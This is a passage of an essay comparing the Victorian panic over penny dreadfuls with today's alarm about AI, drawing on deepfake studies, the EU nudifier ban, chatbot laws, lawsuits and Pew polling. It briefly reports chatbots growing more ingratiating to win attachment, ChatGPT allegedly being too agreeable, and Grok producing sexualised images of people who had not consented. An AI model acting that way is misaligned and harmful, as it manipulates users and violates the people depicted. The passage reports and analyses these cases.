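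Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine *Wired*. Half were not meant to deceive anybody, such as those made by candidates who used AI to translate their own speeches. They argued that someone could have cheaply produced much the same effect as the deceptive ones without AI, by hiring an impersonator or putting a false caption on an old photograph. Misleading material was already plentiful, and people tended to believe whatever suited their side, so a more realistic fake had little additional effect.

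Public concern may have helped prevent the harm that was forecast. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the vote, and the company might have been less careful if nobody had been worried. The reviews also counted public items that went viral, which would miss a private call to one voter. Even so, concern about deepfakes in those elections exceeded the harm anyone has since found.

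### A verdict with a date on it

It would be a mistake to assume that verdict still holds. For most of 2024, the public had no tool that could turn a typed sentence into a convincing video of a politician speaking, with matching sound. Google released one in May 2025. The argument that a false caption works just as well may still be right, but researchers need to test it again with the new tools.

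The text of a penny serial stayed the same, so the notes a reviewer made on *The Wild Boys of London* in 1865 would still have described the serial when the publisher reissued it years later. A chatbot, however, can change within weeks under the same name. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by over three points more than the version from the previous August.

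A chatbot's safety can change just as quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5 it had released in August. The company tested both the old and new models on more than a thousand deliberately difficult conversations in each of three areas and scored how often the replies met its own standards.

| Type of conversation | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
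| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI set the standards and graded the results itself, and the test conversations were much harder than ordinary ones. But if the scores are even roughly right, a study of how ChatGPT treated people with delusions in August was a poor guide to how it treated them in November. Most of the loneliness trials used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Llama-3.1-70B, all from 2024, so their results may make today's chatbots look better or worse than they are.

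Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 rate how relationship-seeking each reply was, from 1 to 10. The average rating rose by almost a point a year. By 2025 the typical model was more than halfway from a neutral setting to the moderately friendly one that had produced the most attachment in their trial. The researchers suspect that companies train models on users' reactions to single conversations, when friendliness is most appealing, and so miss the later decline in its appeal.

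People can also use the same reasoning to avoid ever conceding anything. Someone who predicted disaster in 2024 can say that the next model will bring it, and a company can answer any bad result by saying it has already replaced the model. Both would be easier to hold to account if they said in advance what they expected a particular model to do, and by when. Such predictions are already possible for persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. A researcher can repeat their experiment with a current model to test whether that still holds.

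## Laws, substitutes, labels and age limits

The fifth expectation drawn from Cohen is that remedies will do more to show concern than to reduce harm. Most Victorian campaigners wanted penny dreadfuls banned. They never got a ban, and many turned to publishing better stories instead. People alarmed by AI-generated media have already obtained bans, labelling rules and age limits, though some of these are only days or months old.

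### Blasphemous, obscene or seditious

Kate Summerscale, whose book on the Coombes murder is quoted in *Suspicious Identities in the Victorian Age*, lists only three grounds on which the Victorian authorities could ban a publication: blasphemy, obscenity and sedition. A story in which a highwayman shot a constable was not blasphemous or obscene, and a prosecutor would have struggled to convince a jury that it was seditious.

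Obscenity was the most useful of the three to campaigners. In May 1857 Lord Campbell, the Lord Chief Justice, tried William Strange, a young Fleet Street newsagent, for selling two indecent papers. According to the court report Adcock reprints, Campbell was astonished that anyone could buy such things in the street for a penny. The jury convicted Strange, and its foreman added that cheap publications did more to demoralise the public than expensive ones. Strange said he sold thousands of papers a week and never knew what was in them. Campbell sent him to prison for three months.

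Within days Campbell told the House of Lords that the trade in obscene publications was a trade in poison worse than arsenic, and that summer Parliament passed his Obscene Publications Act. Selling obscene works was already a crime, and Strange had been convicted of it. The new Act let magistrates send the police to search a shop and seize its stock, then have the stock destroyed unless the shopkeeper could show why it should not be.

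The Act did not define obscenity. In 1868 the judges in *R v Hicklin* asked whether a work tended to deprave and corrupt people who were open to such influences and might get hold of it. A boys' serial about burglary could have failed that test, but in practice the courts applied it to sexual material. Magistrates who disliked a violent story therefore had to find some other offence. The magistrate who condemned *Tales of Highwaymen* in 1868 asked the police to pursue its printer for leaving his name and address off the copies, which was illegal whatever the story contained.

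### The seizure of The Wild Boys

Adcock found from contemporary newspapers that police seized copies of a reprint of *The Wild Boys of London* in 1877. They took more than 4,000 copies, and the Society for the Suppression of Vice, a private body, brought the prosecution. Many accounts of penny dreadfuls instead describe a police raid in 1870 or 1871 on the Newsagents' Publishing Company, which was not the firm that published the reprint.

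The ground was obscenity. The society's solicitor, C. H. Collette, conceded that the early issues seemed perfectly moral, but said that the later ones got steadily worse. Adcock was unsure why the serial caused such offence. In a comment quoted in Reynolds News' *Charley Wag, Jack Rann and the Wild Boys of London* (2015), he mentions only some nudity and a flogging. The scenes of attempted rape may also have counted against it.

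Eleven newsvendors received summonses to Bow Street. The magistrate thought the serial less openly obscene than the books he usually dealt with, but possibly more harmful, because it was well enough written not to disgust people. Nine of the newsvendors agreed at once to let the police destroy their copies, and paid two shillings each in costs. John Wells of Theobald's Road refused, saying he would not be treated like a child. Back in court, he pointed out that the story had been on sale for twelve years and asked what the society had been doing all that time. The court laughed when he described the story as "filthy but it is classical", and he then gave in.

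The printers surrendered their plates and promised to recall what they could, so the society dropped the case against them. No jury decided whether the serial was obscene. The reprint stopped at number 74, although the original had run to 103.

The law therefore worked against this one title, but the seizures came about thirteen years after the first number went on sale. The law also did not address the complaint of Hubbard and the magistrates, who were worried about theft, so a serial with just as many robberies but no nudity could stay on sale.

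### Penny healthfuls

By 1895 even people who wanted a ban doubted it would work. The *Publisher's Circular*, quoted by The Victorian Web, questioned how the police could supervise what people read. *Punch* mocked the idea by inventing a "Pernicious Story Punishment Act".

The main alternative was to give boys something better to read. Publishers had been trying this since the 1860s with stories later called "penny healthfuls" or "penny delightfuls". The hero of *The Boy Detective* (1865–66) tells his readers that he too has enjoyed tales of pirates and highwaymen, and promises them equally startling deeds "performed in the cause of honesty". The deeds involve kidnapping, forgery and murder, and the hero sometimes breaks the law, so critics distrusted him as well.

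The best-known substitute was the *Boy's Own Paper*, a penny weekly that the Religious Tract Society launched in 1879. *The Boy's Own Paper, 1879–1967*, from SciPer's index of science in Victorian magazines, traces it to discussions in 1878 about "demoralising serials". Some members of the society's committee feared that so much fiction would weaken its religious message, while others replied that boys would not buy a paper without it. The magazine carried stories by Jules Verne, cricket advice from W. G. Grace and pictures of explorers fighting wild animals. Edwin Brett complained, with some justification, that his religious rivals had copied the model of *Boys of England*.

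SciPer gives the paper's circulation as 600,000 in 1879 and 400,000 in 1900. HistClo's *English Children's Periodicals*, a hobbyist's site, puts the peak at about 250,000. Nobody audited such figures, but even the lowest would match the highest estimate for *Boys of England*.

Most of the paper's readers seem to have been middle-class teenagers. Much of the fiction was set in good schools and comfortable homes, and the practical articles called for materials that few working-class boys could afford. Parents liked the paper too, and probably paid for many of the copies. It therefore sold best to boys whom nobody expected to turn to crime. Eleven years after it first appeared, Hitchman still counted fifteen disreputable serials published from a single lane. According to the Victorian Web's essay, the wholesome papers did not drive out the dreadfuls.

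Nobody asked readers what they would have bought otherwise, so the paper's effect on the dreadfuls is unknown, let alone its effect on crime. It was very successful as a magazine, and for years its profits helped pay for the society's other work. Rising costs and competition, including from Alfred Harmsworth's halfpenny papers, eventually turned those profits into losses. An advantage of a substitute over a ban is that boys still gain something to read if the harm turns out to have been imaginary.

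### The ban on nudifiers

Nobody has proposed fighting sexual deepfakes with a wholesome alternative. On 2 December 2026 the European Union banned nudifiers, AI tools that turn ordinary photographs into nude or sexually explicit pictures. The ban followed the outcry over Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). It is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the EU's AI Act.

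*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban, under which nobody may market or use an AI system to make realistic images, video or sound of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to tools built to make such material, and to general image generators if users can easily get it from them and the company has not installed reasonable safeguards. Grok could fall into the second group, but many of its pictures showed women in bikinis, and those may be lawful under the ban, depending on how courts interpret "intimate parts".

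A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a nudifier site with a turnover of €1 million a year could be fined at most €70,000.

The ban had little visible effect on its first day. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites still opened in Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with an AI-generated photograph of a nonexistent person. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude picture free. The test could not show how the sites would treat a photograph of a real woman who had refused, but their main precaution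 was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent, which they could tick without having asked for it.

One site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have closed, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The European Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to stop such tools from spreading. Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to a Green party press release, APA-OTS's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has herself been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without speed cameras. Her warning is fair, but one day is too short to judge any law.

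Enforcement will be harder against some suppliers than others. Mantzarlis found that the sites depended on large companies such as Cloudflare and Google, which regulators can pressure. But at least two sites appeared to use Qwen, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Nobody can recall every copy of a downloaded model, whereas in 1877 the printers of *The Wild Boys of London* could stop the reprint by giving up one set of plates.

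The ban at least addresses the harm directly. Before it, EU rules acted only after somebody had published an image, relied on victims to find and report it, and set no fixed deadline for removal, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, which is quick by legal standards but still leaves time for people to make many copies.

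Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, or roughly one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight members, all women, had a manipulated sexual image live on one of the sites. That is about 3 per cent of the women, which is still a disturbing figure. "Associated with" is a broad category that included members who appeared on pages advertising a nudifier beside their official portrait, or in search results for pictures that might never have existed.

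The company behind Grok had acted months before the ban. In mid-January 2026, with regulators in several countries investigating, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Some weeks later, Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised pictures from Grok, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented, so outsiders have to keep checking whether such changes work.

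### What labels change

The EU also has rules meant to let people know when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three transparency duties. The Digital Omnibus gave older systems four extra months to comply with one of them.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Companies that provide chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
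| Label deepfakes | People and organisations that publish them, except for private, non-professional use | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text, images, sound and video so that software can detect them | Companies that provide the generating systems | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |

More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to do this. The rules do very little for readers of fiction. A publisher has to disclose AI-generated text only if the text informs the public about matters of public interest, and is exempt if a human editor has reviewed it and taken responsibility for it. A publisher could therefore release an entirely AI-generated novel without telling buyers.

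Experiments suggest that labels affect what people think of a text more than what they do about it. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. Participants trusted a headline less if it was labeled "AI-generated", even when it was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false.

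Labels are even less effective against persuasion. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford gave 1,601 Americans AI-generated arguments about public policy and told some that an AI had written the text. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average, with or without a label. A label will not protect readers from an argument based on invented facts, although they may reasonably think that a good argument is good whoever wrote it.

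Warnings on fake videos also have a limited effect. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced its influence, but many viewers, including some who said they believed the warning, still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

Martin Abel and Reed Johnson ran the most useful experiment on fiction. They had ChatGPT write a short story and told some readers so, while others believed that a published author had written it. Readers who knew about the AI judged the story more harshly, but they offered just as much money and time to find out how it ended. A label on a generated novel might therefore lower its ratings without affecting its sales much. The label would still be useful to readers who object to how AI companies obtained their training data, since they want to know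 where a book came from.

Labels can't work if nobody sees them. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video containing an industry-standard marker to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to read. The EU duties did not yet apply, so platforms may do better now. Since 2023 Amazon has required authors to tell it about AI-generated text, but the rule did not require them to tell readers. This may explain why none of the self-published novels that Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues studied carried a disclosure.

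The Authors Guild has tried the opposite approach, letting writers put a "Human Authored" mark on their books and relying mostly on their honesty. Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and also keeps them out of its recommendations, which changes what listeners hear even if they don't notice the label.

A label also does not help the person shown in a sexual deepfake, because her classmates may know the picture is fake and pass it round anyway. Labels come closest to what Cohen called ritual in cases like this, where the harm does not depend on deception.

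### Rules for chatbots

California passed one of the first laws on companion chatbots in October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). Since January 2026, operators have had to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users they know are under 18, operators must also give a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

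Most of these duties would probably have changed little in the cases that prompted them. Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam Raine to seek help. A three-hour reminder would reach only very heavy users, and a teenager in distress could ignore it. The law still gives companies a financial reason to be careful, and from July 2027 they must report how many crisis referrals they make. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger or that the software has become better at detecting them.

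In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second, more demanding Californian law, named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Operators could be liable if they fail to act. The alerts address the most serious allegation in the Raine case, that nobody intervened when OpenAI's systems flagged his messages. They could save lives, but they will also produce false alarms, and some teenagers may stop confiding in a chatbot that reports to their parents, particularly if the trouble is at home.

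OpenAI supported the law. It had already introduced similar alerts for parents in September 2025, so it had an obvious interest in making its competitors do the same. That would explain its support, though critics could instead take it as a sign that the law is too weak.

### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to be too agreeable. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders.

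The suits rest on consumer protection law, so the states can concentrate on what OpenAI told the public and need not prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. They therefore avoid causation, the hardest question in the Garcia and Raine cases. Some of the complaints also go far beyond children. Idaho's, quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", and some of the states want limits on AI models that improve themselves. Cohen would have recognised the move from one trouble to a much larger one. The larger fear may still be reasonable, but a court order about teenagers' conversations would not address it.

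An attorney general's lawsuit can bring a good deal of publicity whatever the outcome, but it can also produce results. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The case against OpenAI may be harder to assess because, according to Fortune, all the allegations might predate August, when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested that version and found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

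### Character.AI turns to stories

Character.AI, one of the companies that parents had sued, created the clearest modern counterpart of the *Boy's Own Paper*, a feature called Stories. In October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats with its characters. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then ended their access on 25 November. In Stories, which it offered as a replacement, a teenager picks characters and a genre, and the software generates a tale with choices along the way.

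Offering sensational fiction as the safe option is sensible because a story with set choices gives a user far less opportunity to form a relationship with a character or confide in it about suicide. The change addresses the feature that Garcia complained about, which a warning label would not have done.

The Religious Tract Society could only publish its own serials and hope that boys would prefer them to Brett's, whereas Character.AI could introduce the substitute and withdraw the original at the same time. This difference is the main reason today's remedies depend so much more on law and product rules. A Victorian minister who wanted to change what boys read would have had to suppress many titles one by one, but a single decision by an AI company can change millions of people's conversations overnight.

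Users can get around an age limit by lying about their age or going elsewhere. Character.AI said that it would use software to estimate ages and an outside company to check them. Evidence from pornographic websites is discouraging. David Lang and colleagues found that after some American states required these sites to check visitors' ages, Google searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 per cent, while searches for a large rival that ignored the law rose by 48 per cent. Most of those searching may have been adults who did not want to show identification, so teenagers who miss a chatbot might behave differently. Character.AI's own user figures don't distinguish teenagers who have moved to a less strict app from those who have given up chatbots altogether.

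## How the Victorian alarm ended and whether alarm about AI is fading

The sixth expectation drawn from Cohen is that alarm about a new medium will fade. A new law can calm people whether or not it works, and alarm can also die down without one. Complaints about penny dreadfuls faded only after more than thirty years, and it is not obvious why.

### Why panics end

Cohen offered four guesses about why panics end. People may get bored. Panics may go in and out of fashion, like clothes and music. The danger may fail to appear, and newspapers and campaigners may lose credibility after too many false alarms. Or people may accept the warning and absorb it into private life or public entertainment, where it no longer disturbs them much.

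Boredom and fashion are hard to tell apart, since both mean that people lost interest. Critcher lists four factors that researchers have found help end actual panics. A newer and more dramatic problem may displace the old one, a law may seem to settle the matter, controls may reduce the problem, or critics may discredit the people who raised the alarm. In the third case the alarm ends because it succeeded, a possibility that Cohen's guesses don't include.

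The dates don't fit the idea that the Victorian alarm ended because someone refuted it. Thomas Wright questioned the link between penny dreadfuls and crime in 1881, and the Home Office did so in 1888, but the inquest jury in the Coombes case still asked Parliament for a ban in 1895.

Some evidence suggests that people were getting bored with the alarm about penny dreadfuls. According to The Victorian Web, an 1895 mock report in *Punch* called "As the Law Should Be" put a man on trial for the "heinous crime" of writing them. The joke depends on readers having heard the complaint many times before. But *Punch* sold mainly to comfortable, educated people, and other papers kept condemning the serials. The *Dundee Courier*, for example, blamed them for a suicide the following June.

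### The halfpenny papers

By then the serials had a more dangerous opponent in Alfred Harmsworth, a young publisher. In 1893, three years before he founded the *Daily Mail*, he launched *The Halfpenny Marvel*, a boys' story paper at half the usual price, and promised healthier stories. According to its first editorial, magistrates almost daily saw boys who had read dreadfuls, robbed their employers, bought revolvers and set themselves up as highwaymen in the back streets.

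The early stories in Harmsworth's papers were high-minded, but the papers were soon using much the same material as their rivals. The detective Sexton Blake first appeared in the *Marvel* in 1893, then moved to another Harmsworth paper, the *Union Jack*, and ran there until 1933. A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, later joked that Harmsworth had killed the penny dreadful by producing the "ha'penny dreadfuller".

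Harmsworth won over the penny dreadfuls' readers, which the *Boy's Own Paper* had failed to do, mainly by charging a halfpenny. *Boys of England* closed in 1899. If sensational stories really made boys steal, Harmsworth's would have been as harmful as Brett's, and a boy could buy two of them for a penny. The alarm about dreadfuls had also helped him advertise his papers. The *Daily Mail*, which he founded, was still blaming entertainment for crimes by children in 1993, after the Bulger murder.

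The essayist G. K. Chesterton published "A Defence of Penny Dreadfuls" in *The Defendant* (1901). He complained that magistrates habitually blamed cheap novelettes for half the crimes in London, so the accusation was evidently still common after *Punch*'s jokes and Harmsworth's price cut. He thought ordinary people needed stories but could do without fine writing: "Literature is a luxury; fiction is a necessity." He argued that the serials were written on the assumption that courage and loyalty were good, while the books recommending vice and despair lay on educated people's drawing-room tables. His defence was moral and did not depend on crime figures.

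### From the serial to the cinema

Cinema gave critics something newer to worry about. In 1916 the wife of Bramwell Booth, the general of the Salvation Army, wrote to the Home Office that films were "more powerful" than "undesirable literature" and that their influence lasted longer. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) quotes her letter. She still objected to the literature but now thought it the lesser danger. Weekly attendance at British cinemas rose from 7 million in 1914 to 21 million in 1917, so she had good reason to think that films reached more people.

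Displacement therefore explains the later part of the decline well. It can't explain any drop in complaints before about 1910, because purpose-built cinemas were still uncommon in Britain until then. Absorption may explain more of any earlier drop. The Victorian Web traces the serials' detectives and Gothic horrors into the novels of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which respectable adults also read.

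Whether the Victorian alarm was volatile, meaning that it erupted and subsided quickly, depends on what counts as a single panic. Hubbard asked his question in the Commons in 1868, the police seized *The Wild Boys of London* in 1877, and the subject was revived by the Tunbridge Wells murder in 1888 and again by the Coombes case in 1895. Critcher explains that Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow an issue to recur as long as each panic is short, so on their account the Victorians had several short panics.

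If every quiet spell counts as the end of one panic and every new outburst as the start of another, the expectation that panics end can hardly be proved wrong. James Greenwood attacked the serials in 1869, 1873 and 1874, so even the quiet spells weren't very quiet. Individual scandals faded within months, but the belief behind them lasted at least a generation. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so a few calm months now would not prove that alarm about AI was over.

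### The tech panic cycle

Grady and Castro describe a four-stage "tech panic cycle" in their report for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people know the new tool and critics have only just noticed it. In "Rising Panic", threatened industries, politicians and journalists spread the fear until it peaks. "Deflating Fears" begins when the public uses the tool and finds that many of the predicted harms have not happened. By "Moving On", the critics have shifted their attention to a different concern.

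In May 2023 Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the Rising Panic stage, some way short of the peak. They advised governments to wait until the last stage before passing new laws aimed specifically at generative AI. They predicted that fear would fall as people became familiar with the technology, whereas Cohen gave no cause for his guesses.

It gives no dates, however, and the historical cases show that a stage can last for decades. For printed books, Grady and Castro illustrate the "height of hysteria" with newspaper cuttings from 1863 to 1897. If the height of the AI panic began in 2023 and lasted as long, it would end in 2057, and almost no survey taken before then could disprove the forecast.

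Some of their cases also ended differently from how they recommend. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians, a union that feared records would put its members out of work, stopped them from recording. It wound down the ban in return for royalties. Earlier, the composer John Philip Sousa had predicted that recorded music would ruin amateur singing, but he also objected that companies were copying composers' work without paying. Congress gave composers a royalty on such copies in 1909. Musicians had less to complain about once they were being paid, so their complaints might have continued for a long time if a legislature had waited for them to subside before acting.

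Grady and Castro acknowledge that some past concerns were legitimate and that society often adapted to reduce the risks. They were less careful when they criticised a newspaper report that a man had killed himself after talking to a chatbot. They objected that the report implied a causal link and repeated nineteenth-century claims about novels. One report was weak evidence, but a claim can be correct even if it resembles an old mistake, and Sewell Setzer died nine months after they published.

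### Rolling the stone uphill

The psychologist Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, expects the worry about each technology to end without being resolved. The title refers to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder up a hill forever. The public becomes anxious about a new technology, and politicians take up the cause but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no general theory to build on, so they start again with the same basic questions. Before they make much progress, a newer technology arrives and attention shifts to it.

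One of Orben's examples is Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Preston compared many of them to chronic alcoholics. The number of radios owned by Americans had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million in 1940. Orben suggests that many parents today would be delighted if their children listened to radio plays instead of playing with their phones.

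People had recognised this cycle of alarm by 1935, but that evidently did not stop it. In a passage from that year that Orben quotes, Gruenberg, a writer on childhood, observed that films, cars, telephones, comic strips and cheap paperbacks had all alarmed parents in much the same way as radio.

If Orben is right, the fact that an alarm faded doesn't show whether it was justified. She also gives a reason not to wait for an alarm to fade, drawing on the technology scholar David Collingridge. He argued that by the time people can see a technology's bad effects, so much else depends on it that controlling it has become slow and expensive. Orben doubts that governments will ever have enough evidence in time, so they will have to gamble on some decisions. She is also wary of purely precautionary bans, because they may sacrifice benefits as well.

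### Worry without an end

The third forecast comes from the sociologist Sheldon Ungar, who argued in 2001 that worries about nuclear power, pollution and similar hazards differ from moral panics. According to Cavanagh's *Taxonomies of anxiety* (2007), Ungar thought the public raises these worries more often than the authorities do. Blame passes from one institution to another and tends to settle on the routine practices of companies, so there may be no folk devil. Experts contradict one another. Because the feared harm lies in the future, nobody can show that the reaction is disproportionate.

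Ungar's distinction implies that some alarms should last longer than others. Alarm about the Mods and Rockers can end once the public sees that they have stopped coming to Clacton. Nobody can announce that the risk of a reactor accident has passed, so worry about such risks should persist at some level and rise after each accident.

Another sociologist, Sean Hier, replied that the two kinds of worry were more alike than Ungar claimed, and that a society preoccupied with risk would have more moral panics. Cavanagh found both kinds in British newspapers' coverage of the internet between 1995 and 2000. The paedophile in the chatroom was a classic folk devil, but newspapers also blamed internet companies and governments. In 1996 *The Observer* singled out a director of one internet company as a key link in an international paedophile chain.

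Cohen accepted that fears about technology had partly replaced moral panics. He did not count the scare over mad cow disease as a moral panic, but thought the distinction would disappear if people came to see taking such a risk as mainly a moral failure. Many of OpenAI's critics already talk about the company in that way. The alarm about AI also has both of Cavanagh's kinds of culprit. Accused writers such as Mia Ballard make convenient folk devils, while blame for sexual deepfakes shifts between the sites, the companies that support them and the regulators.

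### Asking the same question since 2021

The forecasts differ over what should have happened since 2023. The most useful evidence comes from Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, which has asked adults six times how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
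|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The latest survey covered 3,488 people and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the December 2022 survey began. Over the next eight months the concerned group grew by 14 points, and since then its size has barely changed. Grady and Castro published their report during that rise, so they were right that concern was growing. Three years later, however, it had not begun to fall.

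Their explanation, that familiarity reduces fear, has done no better. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that Americans use chatbots more than ever. In February 2026, 24 per cent of adults used one daily, 25 per cent less often, and 51 per cent not at all. The share who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, according to Pew, although a change in the question's wording makes the comparison inexact. If the explanation were right, this growth in use should have reduced fear at least somewhat by now.

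These are national totals, so regular users may have relaxed while other people became more worried. The age differences make that less likely. McClain (2026) reports in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. They are also among its heaviest users. A 2025 Pew survey found that 58 per cent of adults under thirty had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of all adults. Young adults' greater worry is also a departure from the media panics that Drotner describes, in which older people worry about the young.

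Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, although the figures varied with the wording of the questions. Many people choose a middle answer when the survey offers one, as 37 per cent did in Pew's. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes a mixture of concern and excitement across 37 countries, with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality.

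### What people are worried about

None of this measures alarm about AI-generated fiction, music or pictures. One person asked about "increased use in daily life" could think of fake songs, and another of losing their job, a local data centre or the end of the world. Pew Research Center reports separately that worry about job losses is rising, which could hide a fall in other worries. For example, the total share of concerned adults would have been 52 per cent in both 2023 and 2026 if the share concerned mainly about AI media had fallen from 20 to 10 per cent while the share concerned mainly about everything else had risen from 32 to 42 per cent.

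*From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) reports a Pew survey that asked Americans how they would feel if they learned that AI had helped to make things such as a speech, a song, a painting or a news article. Answers to all seven questions were more negative than positive, but many people expressed no opinion either way. That looks more like mild disapproval than panic. Pew would have to repeat the questions to show whether disapproval is growing.

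Press coverage is harder to measure, because a count of articles about AI would include those about share prices and computer chips. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, offers a rough substitute. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The increase could mean that AI did more harm, that more people used it, or that more journalists were looking for such stories. It does not suggest that journalists had lost interest, but the figures end well before late 2026 and cover all kinds of AI.

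### Which forecast fits so far

For AI in general, Ungar's argument fits best. Concern has stayed high for three years while use has grown. The evidence for flare-ups is weaker. The one large jump in Pew's figures followed the launch of a popular product, and no accident of comparable size explains it. Pew also asks only about once a year, so it could easily miss a surge lasting a few weeks. Between the surveys of June 2025 and June 2026, the Raines sued OpenAI and Grok publicly posted images that digitally undressed women, yet the concerned group grew by only two points, which could be chance.

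Alarm about AI media has come in bursts, including those over Setzer's death, the Grok pictures and *Shy Girl*. A moral panic theorist could call these separate volatile panics, and Ungar could call them flare-ups of one lasting worry. Either description could also fit the Victorian scandals.

Orben's forecast is partly right. Psychologists are now asking whether chatbots are addictive and whether they make people lonely, as their predecessors asked about radio, and much of the published work concerns models that companies have since replaced. But researchers ran large randomised trials within three years of ChatGPT's launch, far sooner than anyone tested the effects of penny serials. Worry about chatbots also hasn't replaced worry about social media. In the autumn of 2026, California restricted both chatbots and teenagers' social media.

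The forecast of a peak followed by a decline has best fitted the fear that deepfakes would swing the elections of 2024. Those predictions failed, much as Cohen's third guess would require. If such failures discredited warnings about AI more widely, Pew's figure should have dropped afterwards, but it barely changed, from 51 per cent before the American vote to 50 per cent the following June.
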